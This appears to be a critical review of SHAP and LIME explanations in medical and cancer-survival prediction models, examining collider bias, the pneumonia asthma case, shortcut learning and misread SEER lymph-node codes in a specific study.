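Changing the model can alter an explanation as much as changing the explanation method does. In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) trained four kinds of model to recognise people who had had a heart attack, using ten variables from 1,500 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. The models were about equally accurate. They report that the most important variables were broadly the same across models, but body mass index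 ranked last in two models, seventh in another and third in the fourth.

LIME was even less stable, at least for the one person examined. Alcohol consumption counted towards a prediction of heart attack in two of the models and against it in the other two. The contributions of body mass index and neighbourhood deprivation also changed direction between models.

Poorhasani and Iancu explained only their CatBoost models, although AdaBoost and random forest did almost as well in localized stomach cancer. There is no strong reason to think that CatBoost's ranking of the inputs describes that disease better than the other models' rankings would. Running SHAP on all three would have been an easy way to compare them. An input that ranked high in every model would be a better candidate for further study than one that ranked high only in CatBoost.

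### How SHAP plots suggest the wrong causes

Suppose that the model predicts well, the explanation is faithful and different methods agree. It is still easy to get the causes wrong. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Explainable AI in Healthcare* by simulating hospital patients with suspected kidney disease, so that they knew the true causes. They trained a model on 20,000 cases and tested it on another 100,000. It had an AUC of 0.80 and its predicted risks matched the observed ones, but its SHAP plot was misleading about three of the four inputs:

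- **Smoking** caused kidney disease by raising blood pressure, but it ranked last. Once the model had the patient's blood pressure, smoking told it little more.
- **Older age** raised the risk of kidney disease in the simulated population but lowered the model's predictions. Age and kidney disease both put people in hospital, so among hospital patients the younger ones were more likely to be there because of their kidneys.
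- **Insulin** had no effect on kidney disease but ranked first. Diabetes caused both the disease and the prescriptions, and the model had no column for diabetes.

The pattern for age is an example of collider bias, a false association that appears when researchers select or compare patients on something that both factors influence. The SHAP calculation can also introduce it, even if nobody has selected the patients. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Glucose is assumed to be 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus some noise. A reading of 125 could come from a person without diabetes who ate 100 grams (85 + 40) or a person with diabetes who ate nothing (85 + 40). Among patients with the same reading, those who ate more carbohydrate are therefore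 less likely to have diabetes. The Shapley values show carbohydrates lowering the risk, although one breakfast doesn't affect whether somebody has diabetes.

Their alternative calculates what would happen if someone set the other inputs instead of observing them, which gives breakfast a value of zero. This method requires a diagram of what causes what, which Carriero and colleagues note is rarely available for clinical models with many inputs.

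Medical papers are inconsistent about whether attributions describe the disease or only the model. *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology* describes SHAP as by far the most widely used attribution method in medicine and oncology, but cautions that popularity is not evidence of causal validity. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of fertility treatment, says that its SHAP values show associations within the model and that changing a high-ranking factor might not change the chance of a birth. By contrast, *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, a guide for model builders, says that interpretability can turn "statistical predictions into clinical insights". Its example is a SHAP analysis of intensive care patients that lists sedative use among the most influential predictors. Doctors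 tend to sedate the sickest patients, so sedative use could easily have the same role as insulin in the kidney simulation.

*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* (2025) argues that causal readings are hard to avoid and lead to two kinds of mistake. Clinicians may trust a model because its explanation fits what they already believe, or reject a sound model because its explanation looks wrong. With the kidney model, for example, a doctor who saw that older age lowered the predicted risk might reject the model even though it was correct about the patients in that hospital. A clinically sensible explanation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good model, so agreement with known factors is weaker evidence that a model is sound. The paper favours basing trust on validating the predictions and studying how the model affects care.

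### What it takes to learn about patients from a model

None of this rules out learning about a disease from a prediction model. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the individual parts of a complex model usually mean nothing by themselves, but that the model as a whole approximates something real, namely how the outcome depends on the inputs. They propose five steps for getting at it. For the relation between tumour size and survival, the steps would go roughly like this:

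1. State the question as a quantity, such as the average five-year survival of patients with a 4 cm tumour.
2. Check that a perfect prediction model could answer it. Here it could, given how age, treatment and the other inputs vary among patients with 4 cm tumours.
3. Choose a calculation that would get the answer from the perfect model. In this case, it is the average prediction over patients with tumours of that size.
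4. Apply the calculation to the actual model and data.
5. Estimate how far off the answer could be, both because the model is imperfect and because the data are limited.

In most published SHAP charts, it's unclear what quantity the bars are supposed to estimate. The choice of outcome also matters. Krzyziński, Baniecki and colleagues (2022), who developed a version of SHAP for whole survival curves in *SurvSHAP(t)*, point out that explaining a single risk score discards information about time. A factor could raise the risk in the first year and lower it later, and an attribution for five-year survival would show only the net result.

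Freiesleben and colleagues tried their method on school records, using a neural network to study how mathematics grades vary with Portuguese grades. The estimate was precise for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 out of 20 but very uncertain outside that range, where there were few students. Most of the uncertainty came from the model rather than the averaging. Their margins of error for the model are valid only if the learning method is right on average, which nobody can test. Even when applied carefully, the method gives only associations.

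Ewald and colleagues recommend measures that compare predictions with real outcomes. Researchers can test whether a factor is associated with survival by training a model on that factor alone and checking whether it beats a constant prediction. They can test whether it adds to known factors by training models with and without it. These conclusions strictly hold only for the best possible model, which Ewald and colleagues say is virtually impossible to guarantee in practice. They also advise correcting for the number of factors tested and using data kept out of training, since pure noise can look important in the training data. A study that ranks many inputs in nine groups of patients will probably produce a few striking results by chance.

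Sundrani and Lu (2021) made an early attempt to attach margins of error to SHAP in cancer. In *Computing the Hazard Ratios Associated with Explanatory Variables Using Machine Learning Models*, they converted SHAP values into hazard ratios, which compare the death rates of two groups of patients. They retrained the model on 1,000 random resamples of the patients to see how much each ratio varied. For 8 of 10 factors in colon cancer, the results agreed with a Cox model, the standard regression for survival data, on whether the factor was statistically significant.

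Agreement was poorer in a dataset with 12 cancer types and 143 variables. The two models agreed on both direction and significance for only 11 of the 29 variables that at least one of them found significant. They gave opposite directions for two types of lung cancer, and Sundrani and Lu favoured the machine learning model because unadjusted survival curves showed that these patients died sooner. But a Cox model estimates the effect of a tumour type after adjusting for age, stage and the other variables. Patients with lung cancer could die sooner than other patients overall but no sooner than others of the same age and stage, so the curves don't show that the Cox model was wrong.

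## What does it show when a model relies on known factors?

Checking for known factors is useful because a model can predict well for bad reasons, and an explanation gives doctors a chance to notice before the model affects patient care. If a survival model relies on age, tumour size and spread, and each shifts the predictions in the expected direction, doctors have less to worry about. Poorhasani and Iancu call this kind of confirmation essential for trust in clinical applications.

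A survival model's reliance on known factors is strong evidence that the model is sound only if faulty models are much less likely to rely on them. Suppose half of all survival models are sound, and 95 percent of the sound ones rely on known factors. If only 20 percent of faulty models do too, a model that relies on them has an 83 percent chance of being sound. If 80 percent of faulty models do, the chance is 54 percent, barely above the initial 50 percent.

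### A model that got asthma backwards

The best-known case of a model failing a check against known risk factors concerns pneumonia. In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. But another method in the project produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015).

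The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have put asthmatic patients in danger. The researchers knew how to fix the asthma problem in the neural networks, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned, so they decided to go ahead only with models they could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had learned the same pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

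Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on data from 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model adds up a separate curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs, so a doctor can inspect every part. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. As in the original project, asthma lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, and the original project had missed both patterns. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

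The curves also exposed oddities in the coding. The heart rate curve looked strange, and the dataset turned out to have no recorded rates between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the data had entered 0 for normal or unmeasured rates, which covered 91 percent of patients. A 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, often meant that nobody had ordered the test. It lowered the predicted risk, presumably because doctors don't order the test for patients who look healthy.

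Asthma is a plausible risk factor for pneumonia deaths, so a chart that ranked the inputs without showing their directions, like Poorhasani and Iancu's, would have listed it without revealing that the model treated it as lowering the risk. Poorhasani and Iancu include a beeswarm plot, which does show direction, for only one of their nine groups, localized colorectal cancer. In that group, older age and greater extension push the prediction towards death, as expected.

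The pneumonia case supports after-the-fact explanations like SHAP only indirectly, because the researchers found the fault by reading transparent models. Whether it counts as a fault also depends on the model's purpose. In the lecture slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the pneumonia model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions. An insurer only needs to know how patients fare under the care they usually get. Similarly, a cancer model that relies heavily on the surgery code may forecast survival well but still be a poor guide to who should have an operation.

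### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

After-the-fact explanations have exposed serious faults in medical imaging models. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined the kind of deep learning systems that researchers had reported could accurately detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Explanation methods showed that the systems relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and they failed in new hospitals.

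DeGrave and colleagues blame the way researchers had collected the training images, which was close to ideal for teaching a model shortcuts. For example, if most images of infected patients come from one hospital and most images of uninfected patients come from another, anything that distinguishes the two hospitals' X-rays will also predict the diagnosis. They add that good results on outside data don't prove that a system relies on signs of disease. An explanation can reveal a shortcut that an accuracy test would miss.

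*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a more direct test of the data using "shortcut detectives", models that each check for one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness. If a detective can separate infected from uninfected patients with an AUC clearly different from 0.5, the dataset contains that shortcut. The test found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The negative results are informative because the test was able to detect shortcuts in COVIDx.

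An X-ray model receives every pixel of the image, including many unrelated to the lungs. Most cancer registry models receive a short list of clinical facts, so a list of their important inputs can reveal far fewer kinds of error.

### Inputs chosen because they were already known

Poorhasani and Iancu chose their 18 inputs because earlier studies had identified and validated them. This is reasonable for a prediction model, but it largely determines what the explanation can show.

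Within a single stage, every patient has the same summary stage, so at most 17 inputs can affect the ranking. Thirteen describe the patient's age, the tumour, its spread or its treatment, and a cancer doctor would not be surprised to see any of them near the top. The other four are marital status, race, sex and whether the tumour was the patient's first, second or later cancer. If all 17 were ranked at random, the top five would include an average of 3.8 of the thirteen, and would consist entirely of them about one time in five. One-hot encoding complicates this calculation, but most of the columns it adds are for tumour types and sites, which are also clinical.

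The AUCs had already shown that the models were clearly doing better than random. The explanation could add evidence against specific faults, such as heavy reliance on marital status or an effect in the wrong direction. The rankings give some reassurance about marital status, but none about the direction of effects in the eight groups without a beeswarm plot.

Barkan, Porta and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-based prediction of overall survival in metastatic renal cell carcinoma*, went further in choosing inputs already known to matter. They studied 322 Italian patients with kidney cancer that had spread, and gave their models nine risk scores calculated from existing prognostic systems along with the usual clinical measurements. SHAP ranked several of these scores near the top. They cited the overlap between their model's top factors and those in the existing systems as support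 for the model's validity, although they had included those systems' scores as inputs.

The comparison of predictions is stronger evidence, because the combined model could have done worse than the existing systems. For three-year survival in 65 patients held out of training, it had an AUC of 0.786, against 0.636 for the best of the four existing systems in the comparison.

### How the outcome rule can inflate the role of age

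Age is among the top inputs at every stage in Poorhasani and Iancu's results. It is a genuine prognostic factor, but their definition of survival could make it look more important than it is. The rule they print works as follows:

- Patients count as survivors if they were alive at last follow-up, at least 60 months after diagnosis.
- Patients count as non-survivors if they died of the cancer within 60 months.
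- Everyone else is excluded.

The excluded patients include people who died more than five years after diagnosis, who would ordinarily count as five-year survivors. They also include people who died of other causes within five years and people whose follow-up ended early. The diagnoses date from 2004 to 2015, so many patients could have died in the years after the five-year mark. Older patients were more likely to die in those years, so the rule removes a larger share of older five-year survivors than of younger ones.

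In a hypothetical example, 100 patients aged 60 and 100 patients aged 80 have the same number of cancer deaths in the first five years.

| What happened | Aged 60 | Aged 80 | Label under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of the cancer within five years | 30 | 30 | Non-survivor |
| Died of something else within five years | 3 | 15 | Excluded |
| Lived five years and died later | 7 | 30 | Excluded |
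| Alive at last follow-up, after five years | 60 | 25 | Survivor |

Under the rule, 60 of the 90 remaining younger patients survived (67 percent), compared with 25 of the 55 remaining older ones (45 percent). Counting people who died after five years as survivors would make the figures 67 of 97 (69 percent) and 55 of 85 (65 percent). Excluding the later deaths widens the gap from about 4 percentage points to 21. A model trained on the remaining patients would learn a large effect of age. SHAP would describe the model correctly, and readers would take this as confirmation of a known factor.

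This is an inference from the printed rule. Poorhasani and Iancu do not report how many patients it removed or try another definition. The average ages they give are consistent with the inference, but they would also be consistent with a purely genuine effect of age:

| Cancer | Average age of survivors | Average age of non-survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Colorectal | 63.2 | 70.0 |
| Stomach | 60.5 | 68.5 |
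| Liver | 55.6 | 64.9 |

Retraining the models with every five-year survivor included would show how much of age's importance comes from the rule.

Researchers can also predict the time until death instead of a yes-or-no outcome, which lets them keep patients whose follow-up ended early. Maia, Cardoso and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning and cancer survival*, did this with hospital registry data from São Paulo. In an earlier study with a yes-or-no outcome at five years, the group could use only 23,338 of 31,916 eligible patients with colorectal cancer, or 73 percent. They also report that yes-or-no models underestimated the survival of colorectal patients by up to 18 percent in the first year.

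### How regularly explanations return known factors

Explanations of cancer survival models usually rank familiar factors highest, in registry, trial and hospital data from several countries. In an early example, *Explainable machine learning can outperform Cox regression predictions and provide insights*, Moncada-Torres, van Maaren and colleagues (2021) studied 36,658 Dutch women who had surgery for breast cancer that had not spread to distant organs. They chose six inputs with automatic selection methods and six on the advice of clinical experts. Three inputs were on both lists, which left nine in total.

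XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees, was better than a Cox model at predicting which of two patients would live longer, with a concordance index of 0.73 against about 0.63. This index works like an AUC for survival times. Age, stage and tumour size mattered most in both models. Tumour type, which the clinical experts had picked, ranked near the bottom in both, so the explanation could at least differ from the experts' choices.

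The Cox model and its significance tests had already ranked the same three factors highest, so SHAP's ranking added little. SHAP was more useful for showing how the factors affected predicted risk. In the Cox model, risk keeps rising with tumour size, while in XGBoost it levels off at about 45 millimetres. In XGBoost, stage also makes a bigger difference to risk for women under 60 than for older women. These findings are more specific than "tumour size matters", and other data could contradict them.

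Pilgram, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning and Machine Learning for Training Five Year Survival Prognostic Models*, used data on 7,563 postmenopausal women from MA.27, a trial of hormone treatments for early breast cancer. They limited the inputs to ten that matched PREDICT v3, an established prognostic tool. The side of the tumour (left or right breast) was almost the only input whose ranking at the top would have been surprising. Across the five models they explained, including PREDICT itself, age, lymph nodes, grade and tumour size consistently had the highest SHAP values.

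The models then had mixed success with new patients. Pilgram and colleagues had fine-tuned one version of PREDICT on the trial data, and its predicted survival probabilities differed from the observed ones by an average of 0.5 percentage points in trial patients held out for testing. The difference was 1 point in 27,064 similar patients from SEER, but 7.9 points in 3,825 patients from TEAM, another breast cancer trial. XGBoost's AUC fell from 0.783 to 0.661 in TEAM. Pilgram and colleagues suggest that differences between countries and in standards of care may be responsible. All of these models relied on sensible factors, which did not indicate that they would perform worse in TEAM.

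Nalela, Rao and Rao (2026), in *Explainable AI for Predicting Mortality Risk in Metastatic Cancer*, gave their models more room for surprises. They used 39 variables, including genetic ones, from 20,338 patients with 27 types of cancer. SHAP ranked these factors highest:

- the number of sites the cancer had spread to
- tumour mutational burden, a measure of how many mutations the tumour carries
- the fraction of the genome that was altered
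- spread to the liver and bones

Nalela and colleagues put the top factors into a Cox model and treated the agreement between the two methods as a sign that the model had learned real biology. However, both analyses used the same patients, so any peculiarity of that group could appear in both. The agreement was also weaker than they suggest. They say that a higher mutational burden raised the risk of death, but their table gives a hazard ratio of 1.00 (95 percent confidence interval 0.99 to 1.00). The ratio probably refers to a single unit of burden, so a small effect could add up over many units, but the interval leans towards lower risk.

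Maia and colleagues included even more inputs that a doctor might not expect to matter, such as the hospital's code and whether the public system, insurance or the patient paid for care. SHAP still ranked stage first in all five cancers, across 371,557 patients in total. This is better evidence that the models confirm a known factor than the same result from a shorter list of purely clinical inputs, because stage also outranked inputs that seemed unlikely to matter.

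Some of the competing inputs also ranked high. The type of payment ranked third for breast, prostate, colorectal and cervical cancer, although the registry lacked this information for more than a quarter of patients. In lung cancer, the time between the first consultation and treatment ranked second. That input includes the value "not treated", which applied to 17 percent of lung cancer patients. Many of them may have been too ill for treatment, so the input could reflect how sick people were as well as how long they waited.

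### Plausible stories for almost any ranking

An explanation for why a factor matters is weak evidence that a model is sound if the opposite result would also have been easy to explain. Barkan and colleagues' kidney cancer model predicted worse survival for patients who started drug treatment soon after diagnosis. The researchers explain that these patients often had cancer that had already spread when doctors found it, which tends to be more aggressive. That is probably right, but if the model had predicted better survival for the same patients, someone could have explained that prompt treatment works.

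A coding problem can also go unnoticed when the explanation is plausible. Poorhasani and Iancu compare the averages for survivors and non-survivors, and say that the differences, such as more positive lymph nodes in non-survivors, agree with the SHAP and LIME results.

| Cancer | Group | Average nodes examined | Average nodes positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal | Survivors | 16.0 | 18.9 |
| Colorectal | Non-survivors | 13.8 | 37.8 |
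| Stomach | Survivors | 11.1 | 43.3 |
| Stomach | Non-survivors | 7.1 | 70.0 |
| Liver | Survivors | 2.5 | 84.1 |
| Liver | Non-survivors | 6.8 | 96.3 |

These cannot be averages of real counts, since a pathologist can't find cancer in more nodes than they examine. Special codes such as 98, for no nodes examined, must be inflating the column on the right. An average of 96.3 for liver cancer would mean that almost all the non-survivors had such a code. The table may therefore show that fewer of the non-survivors had their nodes examined. It doesn't show that they had more cancerous nodes, which is the known factor it appears to confirm.

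Poorhasani and Iancu also say that survivors had more nodes examined, and suggest that this reflects better diagnosis and treatment. The averages fit this explanation for colorectal and stomach cancer, but liver cancer survivors had fewer nodes examined on average.

Researchers still have reason to interpret their models. The intensive care explanation for asthma was also an interpretation of a surprising result, and it was valuable because it referred to something hospitals had actually done. Caruana and colleagues were similarly careful about two small jumps in predicted pneumonia risk, at ages 67 and 86. They suggested that retirement might explain the first, perhaps through changes in activity or insurance. They thought the second might reflect either a change in how doctors treat the very old or a quirk of the model, and proposed training on another sample to see whether the jump persisted.

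### Do clinicians catch faults through explanations?

Explanations can work as a safety check only if their readers notice when something is wrong. Much of the research on clinicians measures other outcomes, such as whether explanations improve clinicians' accuracy or seem convincing to them.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, rated only eight studies (15.7 percent) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5 percent of the time on their own, 87.7 percent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 percent with both a prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. Another of the eight surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated explanations highly for understandability and trust. High trust is desirable only if it falls when the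 model is wrong, which an opinion survey cannot test.

Two other experiments showed participants only correct predictions, so they could not test whether explanations help people reject bad advice. In *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, medical experts judged a model's diagnosis and reasons for five people with Alzheimer's disease, milder impairment or normal cognition. They accepted both the diagnosis and the reasons in 71 percent of responses, and accepted the diagnosis but rejected the reasons in 14 percent. In the remaining 15 percent they rejected the diagnosis, although the model was right every time. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges the same limitation.

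Testing whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's faults requires deliberate errors. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the reasons given for an AI system's insulin doses in ten cases without telling the clinicians. Experts first checked that none of the shuffled reasons described a plausible but rare situation. This design tests whether nonsensical reasons influence clinicians. It is less suited to the fault that worries people most, when the model is wrong but its reasons look sensible. The clinicians also saw the system's original dose, so the experiment tests whether a bad explanation makes the advice less useful. To test the safety argument, researchers would instead give clinicians a faulty model with a faithful explanation and count how often they noticed the fault.

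## Is the code for unexamined lymph nodes a new signal?

The code for unexamined lymph nodes is probably not a new signal. Researchers already knew that patients whose lymph nodes nobody examined can die sooner, and Poorhasani and Iancu have little evidence that this matters only in regional disease. The code could still be useful, because knowing which examinations a patient didn't have can improve a forecast even if it has nothing to do with the tumour. It is hard to tell from the paper whether code 98 does this, partly because of how Poorhasani and Iancu handled its column.

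### Averaging a code as if it were a count

Poorhasani and Iancu include "regional nodes positive" as a numeric input and describe it as the number of nodes positive for cancer. They rescaled every numeric input to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which makes sense for age or tumour size. But this column also contains codes such as 98, which means no nodes were examined, and these codes inflated the paper's averages. Liver cancer survivors are reported to have an average of 84.1 positive nodes but only 2.5 examined nodes.

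It is possible to work backwards from such an average to the share of patients with a code. If a share p of the patients have a 98 and the rest have almost no positive nodes, the average is 98p. For liver cancer survivors, 98p = 84.1, so p is about 0.86. The same calculation for all six groups gives these estimates:

| Cancer | Survivors with a special code | Non-survivors with a special code |
|---|---|---|
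| Colorectal | 19% | 39% |
| Stomach | 44% | 71% |
| Liver | 86% | 98% |

The estimates are rough but not very sensitive to the assumption. If the colorectal non-survivors without a code had three positive nodes each on average, the share with a code would be 37 percent instead of 39.

The other node column has a similar problem, which may explain why liver cancer non-survivors appear to have had more nodes examined than survivors, an average of 6.8 against 2.5. If only about 2 percent of the non-survivors had a real count, those patients would need an average of more than 300 examined nodes each to produce the 6.8. More likely, this column also contains codes, such as the 95 (needle aspiration only) and 99 (unknown) in the data description from SEER (2021). If about 7 percent of the liver non-survivors had one of these codes, the codes alone would produce the 6.8 average.

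The codes also change what the colorectal averages mean. The averages of 16.0 examined nodes for survivors and 13.8 for non-survivors include patients who had none examined, an estimated 19 percent of survivors and 39 percent of non-survivors. Without those patients, the averages are about 20 for survivors and 22 for non-survivors. Codes in the examined column may have inflated both averages, so non-survivors may not actually have had more nodes examined. But the original gap seems to come from whether patients had any nodes examined. Among those who did, there is little sign that pathologists examined fewer nodes in non-survivors.

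A beeswarm plot of the uncorrected column would mislead in the same way. Patients coded 98 would have the reddest dots, so if they tend to do badly, the plot would seem to confirm that having many positive nodes predicts death. A patient who really had twelve positive nodes would be only an eighth of the way up the colour scale and would look almost as blue as a patient with none.

The CatBoost predictions may still be right. Decision trees can separate the 98s from the real counts, and the LIME chart lists 98 as its own value, so the model had probably learned to treat those patients differently. But the results are easy to misread. A SHAP ranking that puts "regional nodes positive" in the top five could reflect the number of cancerous nodes, the lack of an examination or both, and the ranking can't show which.

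### The same fact in two columns

When no lymph nodes are examined, the National Cancer Institute's rules require registrars to enter 98 in one node column and 00 in the other. A decision tree can therefore pick out nearly the same patients by splitting on either column, and small chance differences in training may determine which one it uses.

This undermines the claim that code 98 matters only in regional disease. For the 90-year-old with localized colorectal cancer, having no lymph nodes examined also pushed the prediction towards death, but LIME attributed this effect to the other column.

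The lack of a node examination could also affect predictions for distant disease. SHAP ranked node columns among the top inputs for distant colorectal cancer, and many patients with distant disease never have the operation that would provide nodes to examine. If the model used those columns mainly to identify such patients, unexamined nodes would matter at all three stages of colorectal cancer. Combining the two columns into a single yes-or-no input for whether a pathologist examined any nodes would show whether the regional pattern remains.

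Poorhasani and Iancu checked for overlapping inputs by calculating correlations between the numeric columns. The correlations were generally weak, so they kept all the columns. But special codes can hide an overlap from this check. Suppose 29 percent of colorectal patients have the pair 98 and 00, as the averages roughly imply. Suppose the other patients average 1.5 positive nodes and 21 examined nodes, with a standard deviation of 12 for the number examined. The correlation between the two columns would then be about −0.7. If another 2 percent of patients had a 99 in both columns, the correlation would weaken to about −0.4, although the 98s and 00s would still match perfectly.

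Two more inputs carry some of the same information. One is the surgery code, because patients who have no operation rarely have nodes examined by a pathologist. The other is "CS lymph nodes", which Poorhasani and Iancu describe as the number of nodes with cancer. SEER's data description compares this field to an older one that recorded the highest chain of nodes the tumour had reached, which suggests that it is not a count. Because the attribution is split among four columns, the value for any one of them is a poor guide to how much the model relies on the fact that no nodes were examined.

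### What researchers already knew about missing information

*Prevalence of Missing Data in the National Cancer Database* (Yang, Khera and colleagues, 2021) covers more than 4 million Americans diagnosed with lung, breast or prostate cancer between 2006 and 2015. Trained registrars extract the database's details from hospital records. Two cancer doctors helped narrow the variables to 63 for which a gap probably meant incomplete documentation. A patient counted as having missing data if any of the 63 was blank or unknown.

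| Cancer | Patients with missing data | Two-year survival with missing data | Two-year survival with complete data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-small cell lung | 71.0% | 33.2% | 51.6% |
| Breast | 54.7% | 93.2% | 93.9% |
| Prostate | 39.7% | 91.0% | 95.6% |

The lung cancer gap of 18 percentage points is large, but the two groups of patients were very different. Far more of those with missing data had stage IV disease, and only 21 percent had surgery on the tumour, compared with 50 percent of those with complete data. Yang and colleagues say that missing data may not itself explain the worse survival. They also tested each variable separately, and a missing value for "regional nodes examined" was among those significantly associated with survival. This exploratory analysis didn't adjust for other factors, but they published it five years before Poorhasani and Iancu proposed code 98 as a signal.

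The two findings differ because an unknown value (code 99) means that the registrar couldn't find out what happened, whereas code 98 means that the registrar knows nobody examined any nodes. Poor paperwork can produce an unknown value, but a 98 usually follows from a decision about the patient's care. Yang and colleagues' results are therefore closer to evidence about code 99.

The American College of Surgeons' *Missing Patient Information in SEER Database May Create "Blind Spots"* (2026) reports that White, Prathibha and colleagues found a similar gap in SEER itself. They studied 328,030 patients diagnosed with breast, pancreatic, colon or lung cancer from 2018 to 2020. Among colon cancer patients, 43 percent of those with missing data were alive after three years, compared with 61 percent of those with complete data. Data were missing for 30 percent of colon cancer patients at hospitals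 not accredited by the College's Commission on Cancer, compared with 13 percent at accredited hospitals.

By the College's own figures, studies that drop incomplete records would drop more colon patients from accredited hospitals than from non-accredited ones, although the College concludes the opposite. Accredited hospitals treated 75 percent of the colon patients, so their patients with incomplete records make up about 10 percent of the total (0.75 × 0.13), compared with 7.5 percent from non-accredited hospitals (0.25 × 0.30). Patients from non-accredited hospitals would still be overrepresented among those dropped.

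The finding matters for Poorhasani and Iancu's models because the two researchers excluded every patient with a missing value in any input. Code 98 did not exclude a patient, because it is a valid entry. The results therefore describe patients with fairly complete records, including some who had no nodes examined, and may not hold for patients with less complete records. White and colleagues could not determine why data were missing, but Schelomo Marmor, the senior researcher, lists understaffed registries, coding changes and disease severity among the possible reasons.

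Hospital data show more directly that a decision to test can be informative in itself. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and 272 kinds of laboratory test. For 233 of the tests, simply having had the test was associated with three-year survival, after adjusting for age, sex and race. The timing of a test often predicted survival better than its result. Doctors rarely order blood tests at 4 am unless they are worried about a patient, and patients with a normal white blood cell count at that hour had a lower survival rate (85.4 percent) than patients with an abnormally high count at 4 pm (91.4 percent).

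For 211 of the 233 associated tests, having the test went with lower survival, whereas having a lymph node examination goes with higher survival. The other 22 tests help to explain this apparent contrast. They went with higher survival and included cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors typically order at routine check-ups, so the link with survival depends on which patients get the test. Pathologists mostly examine nodes from people who were well enough for an operation and had a tumour that surgeons thought worth removing, so having the examination is a good sign.

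Agniel and colleagues argue against treating such patterns as noise, since they can improve predictions. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, which presents a more recent cancer model, includes control analyses that measure how much the pattern of testing contributes to the predictions. Poorhasani and Iancu could do the same for node examinations by comparing a model that uses only whether the nodes were examined with one that also uses the result.

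### Why patients with unexamined nodes might die sooner

Poorhasani and Iancu suggest that code 98 may reflect "diagnostic or therapeutic limitations" that lead to worse outcomes. This is plausible, but the phrase covers several different explanations.

| Explanation | How it would lower survival | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| No operation | The tumour stays in the body | Survival among only those patients who had the tumour removed |
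| Frailty | Poor health rules out surgery and also shortens life | Other illnesses, and deaths from causes other than the cancer |
| Treatment before surgery | Patients with worse tumours get it, and it leaves fewer nodes to find | The order of chemotherapy, radiation and surgery |
| Understaging | Doctors miss cancer in the nodes and undertreat it | How doctors assigned the stage, and where the cancer came back |
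| Hospital quality | Hospitals that examine fewer nodes may give worse care in general | Survival at different hospitals, adjusted for their patients |

The most obvious possible explanation is that these patients had no operation. A scan alone can be enough to classify disease as regional, so regional patients with a 98 probably include many whose tumours were never removed. NAACCR's data dictionary has separate codes for patients whose treatment plan didn't include surgery, those who were too ill or too old for it, those who died before it and those who refused it. Poorhasani and Iancu's 18 inputs don't include this information. If the poor survival were concentrated in the patients who were too ill, frailty would be a good explanation, but equally poor survival among those who refused surgery would point towards the missing operation.

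But surgery can't be the whole explanation in every cancer. *Survival benefits from postoperative radiation therapy on lymph node positive patients* followed 5,304 people with pancreatic cancer, all of whom had their main tumour removed. Median survival was 22 months for patients with cancer-free nodes, 15 months for those with cancer in the nodes, and 8 months for the 305 patients who had no nodes removed. Even after an operation, unexamined nodes were a worse sign than cancerous ones. This earlier result is also the clearest reason not to call the prognostic value of unexamined nodes a discovery.

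The pancreatic data also give some evidence about frailty. If patients without examined nodes were dying mainly of other illnesses, the difference should shrink when researchers count only cancer deaths. It hardly shrank, with the medians becoming 24, 16 and 9 months. Frailty could still play a part, since frail patients may not tolerate chemotherapy and so die of their cancer sooner. Yang and colleagues found that patients with missing data had fewer other recorded illnesses than patients with complete data, and suggest that this may reflect fewer medical visits. Having few recorded illnesses therefore does not prove that a patient was in good health.

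Treatment before surgery is especially relevant to colorectal cancer because that group includes rectal cancer. Bundred, Lal and colleagues (2025), in *Lymph node yield as a surrogate marker for tumour biology and prognosis*, left out rectal cancers because most of these patients have treatment before their operation, which affects how many nodes pathologists find. Under the National Cancer Institute's rules, a patient whose pathologist finds no nodes still gets a 98, even after surgery. Poorhasani and Iancu's inputs include radiation but not chemotherapy or the order of treatments.

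There is good evidence that understaging, or something like it, matters in colon cancer. *Impact of Inadequate Number of Lymph Nodes Examined on Survival* reports a five-year survival rate of 46.2 percent for patients with fewer than four examined nodes, all cancer-free, and 57.1 percent for patients with a small number of cancerous nodes (the category N1). After adjustment for recognized prognostic factors, the difference was much smaller, but the N1 patients still had a 9 percent lower death rate. Some of the patients classified as node-negative presumably had cancer in nodes that nobody examined.

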